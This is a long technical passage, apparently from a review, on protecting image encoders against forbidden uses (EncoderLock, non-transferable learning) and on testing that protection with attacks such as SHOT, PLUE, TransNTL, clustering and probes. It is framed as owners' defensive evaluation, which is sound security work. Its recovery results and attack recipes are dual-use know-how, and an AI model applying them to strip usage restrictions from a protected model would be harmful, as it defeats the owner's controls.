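Ding and colleagues looked for the reason with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the model's answer. For a photograph of a tank, the original encoder relied on the main gun barrel. After supervised EncoderLock, it relied on the tracks, and the new head misclassified the tank as an armoured support vehicle. After the unsupervised version, the heat map spread over the whole vehicle. With hand-written prompts, the heat map still highlighted the barrel and the roof, which is consistent with the encoder's weak protection.

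An encoder that lost sensitivity to barrels would be much worse at telling one rifle from another but hardly worse at telling a sedan from a bus. This explanation is plausible but not well tested, because the heat maps cover only a few example pictures. If it is right, an owner deciding which permitted uses to check should look for shared parts as well as related names.

The heat maps may also explain why the generated pictures reduced authorised accuracy more. In a photograph of a springer spaniel, GPT-4's prompts strongly affected how the encoder treated the greenery around the dog. Ding and colleagues suspect that camouflage is the cause, because if most of the generated vehicles are green, training can teach the encoder to suppress green itself.

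### How good the pictures have to be

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and more steps give a cleaner picture. Ding and colleagues kept the refined prompts and varied the number of steps.

| Steps | Prohibited accuracy (per cent) | Authorised accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.25 | 92.71 |
| 10 | 37.56 | 92.25 |
| 20 | 25.60 | 92.31 |
| 50 | 23.69 | 92.86 |

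Generating 1,000 pictures takes about two minutes with five steps (8.2 pictures a second) and about 21 minutes with 50 steps (0.8 a second). The extra 19 minutes are worth it because the pictures only need to be generated once. Adding random noise to the finished pictures similarly weakened the protection, raising prohibited accuracy to 32.02 per cent with the mildest noise tested and 46.30 per cent with the strongest.

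For a fair comparison, Ding and colleagues chose encoders that had lost about the same amount of authorised accuracy. Among these encoders, bad pictures gave much less protection than good ones, so an owner who monitors only authorised accuracy would not notice the difference. Ding and colleagues detected it by testing on real military photographs. An owner who has only a phrase describing the domain has to find a few real photographs, because a low similarity score between prompts is no substitute for that test.

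This experiment used a 2022 version of Stable Diffusion. Newer generators draw more convincing vehicles, which should help somewhat, but the step from 20 to 50 gained only two points, so picture quality may no longer be the main limit. Ding and colleagues also don't use the prompts as class labels, although the owner knows which prompt produced each picture. With one prompt for each type of vehicle, the owner could run supervised EncoderLock on the synthetic set, including its repeated tests with new heads. It is unclear whether this would carry over to real photographs, but it would be easy to test.

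### A vision transformer from Facebook

ResNet-18 is small and was trained with labels, so Ding and colleagues repeated the military test on a vision transformer that Facebook had trained without labels. A vision transformer processes a picture as a sequence of patches, here 16 pixels square. Training this one on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, took about 2.6 days on 16 graphics processors. It belongs to DINO, the predecessor of the DINOv3 family, so it is much closer than ResNet-18 to the encoders that companies now publish.

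New heads reached 21.56 per cent accuracy on the military vehicles after supervised EncoderLock, 18.15 per cent after the unsupervised version and 29.26 per cent after the zero-shot version. Labels gave no advantage in reducing prohibited accuracy this time, though the supervised version still reduced authorised accuracy the least. The result is encouraging because heavy pruning had left visible class clusters in most of the encoders of this kind that its inventors tested.

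On other prohibited domains the results were mixed, even with labels. In these tests of supervised EncoderLock, ImageNette accuracy started at 87.26 per cent.

| Prohibited domain | Prohibited accuracy, before → after (per cent) | Authorised accuracy after (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| STL | 73.50 → 10.53 | 86.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.99 → 36.70 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.31 → 12.07 | 82.62 |
| MNIST | 92.06 → 47.56 | 85.20 |

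The MNIST result is surprising because handwritten digits look nothing like everyday photographs, and such distant domains were usually the easiest to block on the smaller networks. A general-purpose encoder may have so many ways of representing a simple shape that changing a few thousand weights leaves several of them intact.

### Blocking everything except the authorised domain

Source-only NTL, which Wang and colleagues introduced alongside the version that uses prohibited examples, doesn't need a theme. The owner generates samples that closely surround the authorised data and treats them as the prohibited domain in the ordinary NTL loss.

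To make the neighbours, Wang and colleagues use a generative adversarial network. A generator turns random noise and a class label into a picture, while a discriminator learns to spot the fakes and to name the class. Once the generator imitates the authorised data well, they freeze the discriminator and train the generator further on

$$L_{aug} = -\min(d,\ \mathrm{MMD}) + L_{CE}$$

The MMD term measures the distance between real and generated images in the discriminator's feature space, up to a cap of $d$, and pushes the generated images away from the authorised domain. $L_{CE}$, the discriminator's classification loss, stops them from drifting so far that a 7 is no longer recognisable as a 7.

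Wang and colleagues set the distance $d$ to five values from 0.1 to 0.5. Without further constraints, training would move the pictures in the same direction every time, so they also froze progressively larger parts of the generator to produce different directions. Four directions at each distance gave 20 sets of neighbours.

On the five digit datasets, average accuracy on the four unauthorised sets fell by 61 to 83 per cent of its original value, depending on which set was authorised. With real examples of each unauthorised set, it had fallen by 78 to 82 per cent. Authorised accuracy fell by at most 2.4 per cent. Protection was weakest for a network trained on synthetic digits, which still scored 39.2 per cent on MNIST, down from 60.4 per cent, presumably because none of the 20 sets looked enough like handwriting. Training against real MNIST images had cut that score to 10.7 per cent.

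They also combined the method with a secret patch, a faint pattern added to pictures. Pictures from the authorised domain are authorised only if they have the patch. Without it, they are prohibited, as the neighbours are. Accuracy was between 88.9 and 98.9 per cent on patched authorised digits and at most 42.7 per cent on anything else.

Later methods make their neighbours differently. According to Hong and colleagues, H-NTL blurs, sharpens or solarises the authorised pictures (solarising inverts their brightest tones), and CUTI-domain adds generated pictures with random styles.

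### Choosing between them

Zero-shot EncoderLock suits an encoder with many legitimate uses and one forbidden use that the owner can name. Source-only NTL would be a poor choice there because it does not distinguish prohibited domains from permitted ones. If it worked as intended, it would make the encoder perform poorly for a permitted use, such as classifying animals, as well as for a forbidden one, such as classifying tanks.

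The method might not block transfer to photographs of tanks, because its training doesn't cover unfamiliar content in an ordinary style. The manufactured neighbours show the authorised classes in unfamiliar styles, such as a smeared church or an oddly coloured dog. Wang and colleagues tested the method on domains that share the same classes, using the head that ships with the model. Since the method uses the original NTL loss, it has the same weakness against new heads.

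Source-only NTL makes more sense for a finished classifier with one narrow job, behind an interface that returns only answers. For example, a company that reads the digits on its own gas meters may want the model to fail on house numbers, bank cheques and anything else people might try, and no list of themes would cover all of that. The drawback is that the model becomes brittle, and the company's own customers will sometimes send in blurred photographs of gas meters. Hong and colleagues report that even NTL and CUTI-domain models do badly on slightly altered authorised pictures, and source-only training directly trains the model to fail on them.

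Zero-shot EncoderLock fails when the generator can't produce realistic images of the theme, as may be the case for an unusual kind of medical scan, or when the prompts don't cover the variety of images an attacker will use. There is little reason to take that risk for military vehicles, because anyone can download real photographs, which gave better protection and reduced authorised accuracy less. The company with 1,000 photographs should train on those and generate images only for vehicle types missing from its collection.

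## Testing the protection by adapting it on unlabelled data

Before publishing a protected model, its owner can run source-free domain adaptation methods on it to see what an attacker with unlabelled pictures would get. These methods are public, and an attacker can apply them without knowing how the protection works. They start from a complete classifier and usually retrain its encoder, so they suit tests where the weights are published and the prohibited pictures show the same classes as the authorised ones.

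The attack uses no labels, but the owner needs some to measure how well it works. The owner can, for example, run the attack on four fifths of the prohibited pictures without their labels, then measure accuracy on the labelled remainder.

### How SHOT repairs a model

SHOT (source hypothesis transfer; Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) freezes the head and retrains the encoder until the embeddings of the new pictures suit that head. The head's weights record roughly where each class lay in the authorised domain, so they partly replace the authorised data the attacker lacks.

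One part of the loss rewards answers that are confident on each picture and varied across the whole set:

$$L_{IM} = \mathbb{E}\big[H(p(x))\big] - H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(x)]\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the model gives for picture $x$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, a model that gives both equal probability on every picture scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, and a model that confidently gives every picture the same answer also scores 0. To reach the minimum, −0.69, a model must make confident predictions that are split equally between the two classes.

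The second term matters a great deal against protected models because they tend to put most prohibited pictures into one or two classes, and training for confidence alone would reinforce those predictions. But the term relies on the attacker's pictures being spread fairly evenly over the classes. If 90 per cent of them showed tanks, it would cause the model to assign many of the tank pictures to other classes.

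Confident, balanced answers can still be wrong, so SHOT adds pseudo-labels. It computes a centre for each class $k$ by averaging all the embeddings, weighted by the probability of that class:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_x p_k(x)\, f(x)}{\sum_x p_k(x)}$$

SHOT gives each picture the label of its nearest centre. It then recomputes each centre as the unweighted average of its members, reassigns the pictures once, and trains the encoder on the new labels. It updates the labels regularly as the encoder improves.

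The toy encoder that moved two prohibited classes from −1 and +1 to 9 and 11 shows how little information this step needs. The old head puts every picture in the upper class, but it is very slightly less sure about some of them. It gives the lower class a probability of 0.000123 at 9 and 0.0000167 at 11. If the classes are equally common, weighting by these tiny numbers puts the lower class's centre at 9.24. The upper class's centre is at 10.00, because all its weights are close to 1. The pictures at 9 are nearer the first centre and those at 11 are nearer the second, so every pseudo-label is correct, even though the head's own answers are right only half the time. (SHOT compares the angles between embeddings. The toy uses plain distance because angles mean little for a single number.)

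This works because the protection kept the classes in order. If the owner had sent the upper class to 9 and the lower one to 11, every pseudo-label would be wrong and the adapted model would have zero accuracy. The owner might publish the model because of that score, but an attacker who looked at one picture from each group would spot the swap and correct it. The owner should therefore score the adapted model twice, first with its class names unchanged and then with the one-to-one matching of answers to classes that gives the highest accuracy.

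### What the other methods add

NTLBench includes SHOT and five later methods. They differ mainly in how they decide which guesses to trust.

NRC (2021) trains the model to give similar predictions for each picture and the pictures whose embeddings lie closest to it. It gives more weight to pairs in which each picture is among the other's nearest neighbours, because they are more likely to share a class.

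CoWA (2022) assigns each picture a confidence score and gives low-scoring pictures less weight in training. The score combines the model's probability with how clearly the picture belongs to one cluster of embeddings. CoWA also trains on blends of two pictures.

AdaContrast (2022) corrects each image's pseudo-label by a vote among its neighbours, and updates the votes with each batch. It adds a contrastive loss that keeps different images apart but skips pairs with the same pseudo-label, and it trains the model to give a heavily altered copy of an image the same label as a lightly altered one.

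PLUE (2023) uses a similar vote and contrastive loss, but it also measures how much the neighbours' votes agree. A picture with split votes counts for less in training, which limits the harm from bad labels.

DIFO (2024) uses a vision-language model such as CLIP to adapt the target model. It alternates between tuning the vision-language model's text prompts on the unlabelled images and training the target model to match the tuned model's predictions.

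NTLBench leaves out a kind of adaptation that takes much less computation, which Devalapally and colleagues include in their review of the field. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which store the average and spread of each feature in the training data and use them to standardise new inputs. An attacker with the weights can replace the stored values with ones computed from unlabelled prohibited pictures. This re-centres the features inside the network without any training. Hong and colleagues used a VGG-13 network without such layers, so their results don't test this method. The ResNet-18 in the military-vehicle experiments normally has them, and an owner of such a network should try the replacement first because it takes minutes.

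### What adaptation recovers on NTLBench

Hong and colleagues ran all six methods against five protections on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (called STL so far). The protections were NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain, a 2024 successor to CUTI-domain. The attacker had the model's weights and a tenth as many unlabelled pictures as the training set, and adapted the model for up to 50 passes through those pictures.

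The table gives accuracy on the prohibited pictures in per cent, with the strongest attack on each protection in bold.

| Protection | Before | SHOT | CoWA | NRC | PLUE | AdaContrast | DIFO | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9 | 29.6 | 12.4 | 19.8 | **52.8** | 9.8 | 9.2 | 77 |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 34.7 | 12.7 | 35.5 | **63.8** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 97 |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 41.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 20.1 | 12.1 | **42.1** | 58 |
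| SOPHON | 24.8 | **56.7** | 26.1 | 55.6 | 41.1 | 33.4 | 51.3 | 78 |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 12.2 | **43.6** | 11.3 | 10.4 | 59 |

The recovered share is the part of the removed accuracy that the strongest attack restores. An unprotected model scored 65.7 per cent on these pictures, so

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the attack} - \text{accuracy before}}{65.7 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

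NTL removed 55.8 points, and PLUE restored 42.9 of them, or 77 per cent. Every protection lost more than half of its effect to an attacker with no labels, and CUTI-domain lost nearly all of its effect. This fits the suspicion that these protections largely prevent the old head from telling the classes apart but leave the classes separated in the embeddings.

Which attack is strongest depends heavily on the protection. An owner who tested CUPI-domain with SHOT alone would have seen 11.3 per cent both before and after the attack and might have concluded that it was safe, but PLUE reached 43.6 per cent. Against H-NTL, SHOT was stronger, reaching 41.9 per cent compared with 20.1 for PLUE. For every protection in the table, the better of the two came within 0.2 points of the strongest result. Running both is therefore a good minimum, though the evidence comes from one pair of datasets and one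 fairly old network, and Hong and colleagues give a single figure for each run with no spread.

Some of the low numbers come from failed attacks. When AdaContrast and DIFO adapted the NTL and CUTI-domain models, accuracy on the authorised pictures also fell, from about 84 per cent to about 9. In both DIFO runs, accuracy on both domains ended at exactly 9.2 per cent, which strongly suggests that the model was assigning every picture to the same class. A likely cause is that the protected model's initial predictions were nearly all one class, and training on them made the imbalance worse.

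An attacker could notice such a collapse without any labels, because counting the answers would show nearly all of them in one class. They could then restart with a lower learning rate, a stronger balance term or fewer passes. So the owner should also count the answers in every run, discard collapsed runs and retry with other settings. The owner can then use the held-back labels to pick the best run. An attacker doesn't have these labels, so this somewhat overestimates what they would achieve, but before a release that is safer than underestimating it.

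An attack can succeed even if it lowers accuracy on the authorised domain. SHOT lowered the CUTI-domain model's authorised accuracy by 49.8 points, but an attacker who only wants to classify images from the prohibited domain won't mind, and can keep a copy of the original model for everything else. With H-NTL, SHOT raised prohibited accuracy by 32 points and lowered authorised accuracy by only 0.6.

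### Two comparisons the benchmark lacks

The 65.7 per cent in the formula is the accuracy of an unprotected model before any adaptation. Adaptation would probably have improved that model too, but NTLBench doesn't report by how much. If it had reached 75 per cent, CUTI-domain's recovered share would be 83 per cent instead of 97, because the protection would still be lowering the attacker's accuracy by 11 points. An owner can measure this by running each attack on the original model as well, with the same pictures and settings. Without that comparison, the owner can't tell whether an adapted model at 64 per cent has lost its protection or whether the protection still lowers its accuracy by a useful amount.

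The benchmark also doesn't compare the attacked models with public models that an attacker could use instead. OpenAI reported in 2021 that CLIP classified 99.3 per cent of STL-10 correctly without training on that dataset, so an attacker who wanted to classify those pictures would have no reason to break a protected VGG-13 and get 64 per cent. NTLBench therefore tests whether the protection holds on pictures that an attacker could classify without breaking it. The danger is greater with pictures that public models handle badly, such as unusual medical scans. DIFO would be less useful there, because it depends on a public model for guidance. Even on the benchmark's pictures, that guidance helped less than one might expect, since DIFO beat SHOT on only one of the five protections, and by 0.2 points.

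None of the six methods applies directly to the tanks, because the old head has no outputs for them. An attacker with open weights could cluster the embeddings, train the encoder and a new head to predict the cluster numbers, then cluster again. Researchers have trained encoders from scratch in roughly this way since 2018. NTLBench doesn't include this procedure, so an owner whose prohibited domain has new classes will have no published results to compare against. The owner should again put the unprotected encoder through the same procedure, since repeated clustering can also make an encoder worse.

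### Attacks designed for these barriers

Purpose-built attacks can do better than general adaptation methods. Hong et al. (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier Is Fragile*, introduced TransNTL, which improved accuracy on the prohibited domain by up to 72 per cent using a tenth of the authorised data. It needs no prohibited pictures, labelled or unlabelled. In NTLBench, it brought the five protected models to between 44.3 and 63.7 per cent accuracy on the prohibited pictures. It beat all six adaptation methods on H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain. Including TransNTL in the calculation raises the recovered share for H-NTL from 58 to 96 per cent.

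An owner who tests H-NTL with only the adaptation methods could therefore badly misjudge it. Hong et al. also report that adding a term to the protective training defends against their own attack.

The redrawing attack by Xiang and colleagues, which they call JailNTL, gained up to 55.7 percentage points without changing the weights.

### Clustering the embeddings of a frozen encoder

When an interface returns only embeddings, the obvious first test is to cluster them. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024), Lowe, Haurum and colleagues froze unprotected encoders trained only on ImageNet and clustered their embeddings of datasets outside the training data. The clusters often matched real classes. On data far from ImageNet, encoders trained without labels typically produced better clusters than encoders trained with them, so owners of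 label-free encoders like DINOv3 have particular reason to run this test.

An attacker can judge a clustering without labels by its silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point lies to its own group than to the next nearest one. In one study, the score closely tracked how well the groups matched the true classes when it was computed after compressing the embeddings to a few dimensions. An attacker can therefore cluster the data in several ways, perhaps with raw and standardised embeddings, or with ten groups and fifty, and keep the clustering with the highest score.

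The owner can do the same and then name each group after its most common true class. The resulting accuracy needs a baseline, because small groups look purer by chance. If 1,000 pictures in ten equally common classes fall at random into 50 groups of 20, the most common class in a group will typically have about four members. Naming groups this way then gives roughly 20 per cent accuracy, twice the rate of guessing, even though the embeddings contain no information. The owner can estimate the baseline for any number of groups by shuffling the true labels and repeating the calculation.

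### Re-centring a head that no longer fits

When the classes are the same in both domains, the attacker can keep the old head and correct it. Xie, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Boundaries Matter*, measured how much performance this recovers for a fake-image detector. The detector used a version of CLIP as its encoder and a head that gave each image a single real-or-fake score. They kept the encoder frozen and tested the detector on 14 collections of forgeries that were not in its training data.

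The simplest repair is to move the threshold from zero to the midpoint between two medians: the median score of the lowest-scoring tenth of the unlabelled pictures and that of the highest-scoring tenth. Before the shift, the detector favoured "real", recognising 88 per cent of real pictures and 72 per cent of fakes. Afterwards, it recognised 81 per cent of real pictures and 83 per cent of fakes.

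| Head on the frozen encoder | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Original head | 80.0 |
| Original head, scores re-centred | 82.2 |
| All weights retrained on guessed labels | 80.1 |
| Full method | 84.4 |
| New linear head trained with true labels | 93.8 |

A shift doesn't change how the pictures rank by score, so it can't fix a boundary that points in the wrong direction. The full method also turns the boundary. It links each picture to the 240 others with the most similar embeddings and spreads the most confident predictions along those links to guess labels. It then adjusts the head on those labels in only 32 directions, chosen from the ways pictures with uncertain predictions vary. This restriction matters because retraining all 769 numbers in the head on the same labels brought almost no improvement.

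Even the full method recovered only about a third of the gap between the original head and the one trained with labels. Information about the labels was present, since on average 91 per cent of a picture's five nearest neighbours shared its label, but Xie and colleagues couldn't extract most of it without labels. SHOT, which retrained the encoder on the same unlabelled pictures, reached 81.8 per cent, which was worse than their full method.

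These encoders were unprotected, and the change in the data was natural. The old head would usually be much less reliable on a protected encoder. Xie and colleagues found something similar with AI-generated documents, where the original detector performed close to chance and many of the pictures it most confidently classified as fake were real. An attacker in that position would do better to cluster the data first and then label the clusters by looking at them.

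Re-centring also works to some extent on DINOv3. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) describes linear heads trained to predict properties of a scene, such as an animal's position, in one of two visual styles. After subtracting each style's average embedding, the correlation between prediction and truth was 0.91 when the heads were tested on the same style and 0.65 when they were tested on the other. So a direction learned in one style keeps much of its predictive power in the other once the averages match.

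### Borrowing a head from another encoder

A head trained on one encoder can also be moved to a different one with unlabelled examples. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) did this with two language models. They ran the same 600 sentences through both, subtracted each model's average vector, and found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of internal vectors. They then applied that rotation to a linear head built for the first model and used the head on the second.

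The score was the chance that a head ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On three tasks that depended only on the input text, the moved heads kept 94 to 99.5 per cent of the above-chance score of heads trained directly on the second model. For harmful requests, the moved head scored 0.978 and the directly trained head 0.980. On TruthfulQA, a set of true and false statements, the moved head kept only 86 per cent. Using unlabelled examples similar to the task's, instead of general sentences, raised the TruthfulQA score from about 0.81 to 0.86.

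The simplest head, which uses the line between the average vectors of the two classes as its direction, transferred best. More flexible methods of aligning the two models matched the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the heads less well, because they shrank directions that the heads needed but along which ordinary text rarely varies.

An attacker might use such a rotation if somebody had published a tank classifier for another company's encoder. But a rotation keeps all distances the same, so it can't separate classes that the protected encoder has mixed. The attacker would also already have a working classifier on the other encoder, so moving it would help only if the protected encoder were better at telling tanks apart. Alpman and Altun tested unprotected models on text, not pictures.

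### What this means for an encoder behind an interface

When the encoder is frozen, clustering or re-centring can do no better than a strong head trained with labels. The fake-image results suggest that these methods can do much worse. An owner whose encoder passes a demanding labelled test can therefore be fairly confident that it will also resist attackers who have no labels and see only embeddings.

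The ceiling holds only if the labelled test is good enough. A head trained on 100 labelled pictures may do worse than an attacker who clusters 50,000 unlabelled ones and names the groups. The owner should also test clustering, using as many pictures as an attacker could plausibly send. Limiting the number of queries offers little protection, because Alpman and Altun needed only 600 sentences, and an attacker can save every embedding and reuse it.

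Keeping the weights private still helps the owner substantially, because it rules out SHOT, PLUE and TransNTL, the methods that caused most of the damage in NTLBench.

### Unlearning during adaptation

An owner who adapts models for customers can also use the unlearning method of Devalapally and colleagues. One of their examples is a land-use model that is adapted to a new country and should no longer recognise airports there.

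The method starts with an artificial image and changes it until the model confidently assigns it to the class to be forgotten. It then sets that class's probability to zero in the model's output and rescales the rest to form a training target. If the output was 90 per cent airport, 6 per cent factory and 4 per cent farmland, the target is 60 per cent factory and 40 per cent farmland. The same training step moves the model towards this target and adapts it to the customer's unlabelled pictures. The method then changes the image again to find whatever the model still associates with airports.

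Devalapally and colleagues tested this with three forgotten classes, none of which appeared in the unlabelled pictures.

| Dataset | Forgotten classes, ordinary adaptation → with unlearning | Other classes, ordinary adaptation → with unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 58.1 → 0.0 | 75.8 → 75.1 |
| Office31 | 90.1 → 0.0 | 76.8 → 76.6 |
| DomainNet-126 | 38.7 → 0.0 | 67.7 → 65.6 |

A model originally trained without the forgotten classes also scored zero on them and did about as well on the rest. The method works very well for stopping an adapted model from predicting classes the customer should not have access to, with little loss of accuracy.

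The method protects only the adapted copy, not the original weights. It also assumes that the customer's pictures contain none of the forgotten classes, whereas the attacker in the tank case has a folder full of tank pictures. These accuracies are also computed from the model's own class predictions. A model can stop predicting "airport" and still cluster airport pictures together in its embeddings, so an owner who returns embeddings to customers would have to test them with a new classification head before relying on this method.

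## Measuring with probes what the encoder still reveals

The owner of a protected encoder can measure what it still reveals by training new heads, called probes, on its frozen embeddings of prohibited pictures, using the true labels. If a well-trained probe can't tell tanks from rocket launchers, an attacker who sees only the embeddings probably can't either. But a probe can also score badly because its training failed, and several of the lowest accuracies in the literature seem to have this cause.

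### Why the evaluator uses labels that the attacker lacks

For a frozen encoder, a strong probe trained with labels is a more demanding test than an attack without them, because both use the same embeddings but the probe has more information. The result also stays useful for longer, since even a better clustering method published later shouldn't beat a well-trained probe on those embeddings.

### The protocol

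An owner can run the test in this order:

1. Split the labelled prohibited pictures into training, validation and test sets, run them through the frozen encoder, and save the embeddings.
2. Standardise each feature by subtracting its average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation there.
3. Train several kinds of head on the embeddings, from a linear one to networks with a few layers.
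4. Vary the amount of labelled data, from about a tenth of the training set to all of it, and vary the learning rate over several powers of ten.
5. Repeat each run from several random starts.
6. Pick the best settings on the validation set, measure accuracy once on the test set, and count how often the probe gives each answer.
7. Put the unprotected encoder and some reference encoders through the same steps.

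*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes a careful linear probe. It standardises the features with statistics from the training data only, then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The optimiser, L-BFGS, runs for up to 2,000 iterations and sets its own step sizes, so a badly chosen learning rate can't spoil the result.

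Probing with one kind of head isn't enough, because the result can depend on the head. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) describes a test on animal behaviour in which a generic recipe beat a trained encoder, BAMS, by 23.8 points with a linear classifier, but the two were level with a head that took account of time. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that the ranking of 15 encoders of blood-cell images can also change with the probe. An owner who compares two protections with a single head may therefore pick the wrong one.

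Ding and colleagues follow much of this protocol. They train each head with the Adam optimiser and stop when the result hasn't improved for ten rounds. When they gave the heads the whole training set instead of a tenth of it, the protection weakened only slightly. They don't mention standardising the embeddings, although that step matters.

Repeated runs matter because both the probe and the protective training depend on chance. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a study of contrastive losses, trains each encoder from four random starts and puts five probes on each. It averages the five probes' results and calculates the uncertainty from the four encoders. Ding and colleagues report no such uncertainty for EncoderLock's digit results. For supervised EncoderLock on VGG-11, with SVHN authorised and MNIST-M prohibited, they give an accuracy on MNIST-M of 32.2 per cent in one table and 14.6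 per cent in another. They don't explain the difference, but separate training runs could easily produce it.

Choosing a probe on the validation set also avoids the inflated score that comes from choosing it on the test set. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed every layer of several encoders of brain recordings. Picking the best layer by its test score raised the reported result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a security test this error is cautious, because it overstates what an attacker would get, but it also makes a protection look worse simply because the owner tried more heads on it.

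### Sixteen heads and only four accuracies

The main evidence that supervised EncoderLock resists any head an attacker might choose comes from Ding and colleagues, who tested 16 heads on a VGG-11 encoder with MNIST as the authorised dataset and USPS as the prohibited one. The 16 heads produced only four different accuracies.

According to a description of USPS published by Stanford, the test set has 2,007 images, with these counts for four of the digits:

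| Probe accuracy (per cent) | Heads with this accuracy | Matching digit | Test images of that digit | Share of 2,007 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.89 | 12 | 0 | 359 | 17.89 |
| 13.15 | 2 | 1 | 264 | 13.15 |
| 9.87 | 1 | 2 | 198 | 9.87 |
| 8.47 | 1 | 6 | 170 | 8.47 |

Each accuracy is exactly what a head would score by giving the same answer to every picture. A head that got some digits right and others wrong could score any of about 2,000 values, so a coincidence is very unlikely. Almost certainly, twelve heads always answered "0", two always answered "1", one always answered "2", and one always answered "6".

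The same numbers appear in the main results. Supervised EncoderLock's prohibited accuracy on USPS is 8.47 per cent both for VGG-11 with MNIST authorised and for ResNet-18 with synthetic digits authorised. With USPS authorised, VGG-11 scores 11.35 per cent on MNIST, which is what a head would score by labelling every image a one, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones. Other results can't be explained by a constant guess. The 41.4 per cent on house numbers, for example, must come from a head that learned something.

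If a head gives every picture the same answer, the encoder may have no usable information left, or the head may have failed to train. The toy encoder shows how training could fail. Suppose it places two equally common prohibited classes at 9.99 and 10.01. A head that multiplies the embedding by 1 and adds a constant of −10 gives them scores of −0.01 and +0.01, which separates them perfectly. But if one training step adds 0.01 to both the multiplier and the constant, both scores rise by about 0.11, more than five times the gap between them, and the head now gives every picture the same answer. Training can go on like this for a long time, and the head's final answer depends on when training stops. Standardising the embeddings moves the classes to −1 and +1, where almost any head separates them.

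There is some evidence for each reading. A head that trains properly on useless embeddings learns only how common each class is, so it always predicts the most common one. Twelve heads always predicted "0", the most common class in USPS, with 1,194 of the 7,291 training images. Of two other heads, one always predicted "2" and the other "6". A random tenth of the training set has about 119 zeros, 73 twos and 66 sixes, so a properly trained head would be unlikely to settle on either. At least these two heads seem to have stopped training before learning even the class frequencies.

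However, Ding and colleagues plotted the embeddings of another supervised encoder, with MNIST-M authorised and USPS prohibited, and the prohibited digits barely grouped by class. Their plotting method adapts to local distances, so it would probably have shown any small, tight clusters. All 16 heads also scored above 99 per cent on the authorised digits, which rules out a simple bug in the heads but not a problem with the scale of the prohibited embeddings.

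Both readings may be partly right. The encoder may map the prohibited images to almost the same point, leaving small differences that ordinary training misses.

### Checks that tell the two readings apart

The quickest way to check that a probe has trained is to measure its accuracy on its own training pictures. The smallest of the 16 heads has 250,000 weights and about 729 training pictures, so it can memorise them all unless their embeddings are nearly identical. If a probe memorises its training pictures but fails on new ones, that is fairly good evidence that the useful information is gone. If it gives the same answer for every training picture, its test accuracy is very weak evidence of this.

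The next step is to standardise the features and train again with learning rates from, say, 0.00001 to 1. The owner can also use a classifier that needs no step-by-step training. Ridge regression finds the weights of a linear head directly:

$$W = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top Y$$

The rows of $Z$ are the standardised training embeddings, and each row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the true class and 0 elsewhere. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The formula has no learning rate or stopping point to set, but the choice of $\lambda$ still matters. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, linear probes on an untrained DINOv3 explained 33 per cent of the variance in the positions of drawn figures with a fixed penalty, and 66 per cent with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The encoder held the same information both times, but the fixed penalty suppressed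 features that varied little. An owner should therefore try values of $\lambda$ over many powers of ten.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a useful last check because it needs no fitting. It gives each test image the label of the training image with the closest embedding. Because it only compares distances, it works even when the embeddings differ very slightly. If the classes are completely mixed, it should get about 11 per cent of USPS right, which is the chance that a random training image and a random test image show the same digit. A score of 50 per cent would show that the 16 heads had failed to train.

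Together, these checks take minutes on saved embeddings. An owner should also report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, because a probe that predicts the same one of ten classes every time scores exactly 10 per cent on it. Nobody has published such checks for the encoder in the sweep, so how much it still reveals is unknown. The sweep covered only one supervised encoder, and Ding and colleagues report no such sweep for unsupervised EncoderLock.

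### Why a failed probe doesn't clear an encoder with open weights

An attacker who has the weights can change the embeddings, so a probe's accuracy on the frozen encoder is no longer an upper limit on the accuracy they can reach. NTLBench shows how large the difference can be. In it, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on labelled prohibited pictures in four simple ways, retraining either the last layer alone or the whole network, and starting the last layer from either its old weights or random ones.

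| What the attacker trained | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 24.8 | 11.3 |
| New last layer only | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| Old last layer only | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 24.5 | 11.0 |
| All weights, with a new last layer | 37.8 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 68.5 | 53.1 |
| All weights, with the old last layer | 17.6 | 8.8 | 53.3 | 72.9 | 58.4 |

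The figures are percentage accuracies on the prohibited pictures. The second row is a probe in the sense used here, and it recovers essentially nothing from four of the five models. The probe reached only 9.6 per cent on the NTL model, but adapting the model's weights without any labels raised accuracy to 52.8 per cent, so an owner who relied on the probe alone would wrongly conclude that the model is safe. For CUTI-domain, the best labelled attack reached 15.9 per cent and the best unlabelled one reached 63.8.

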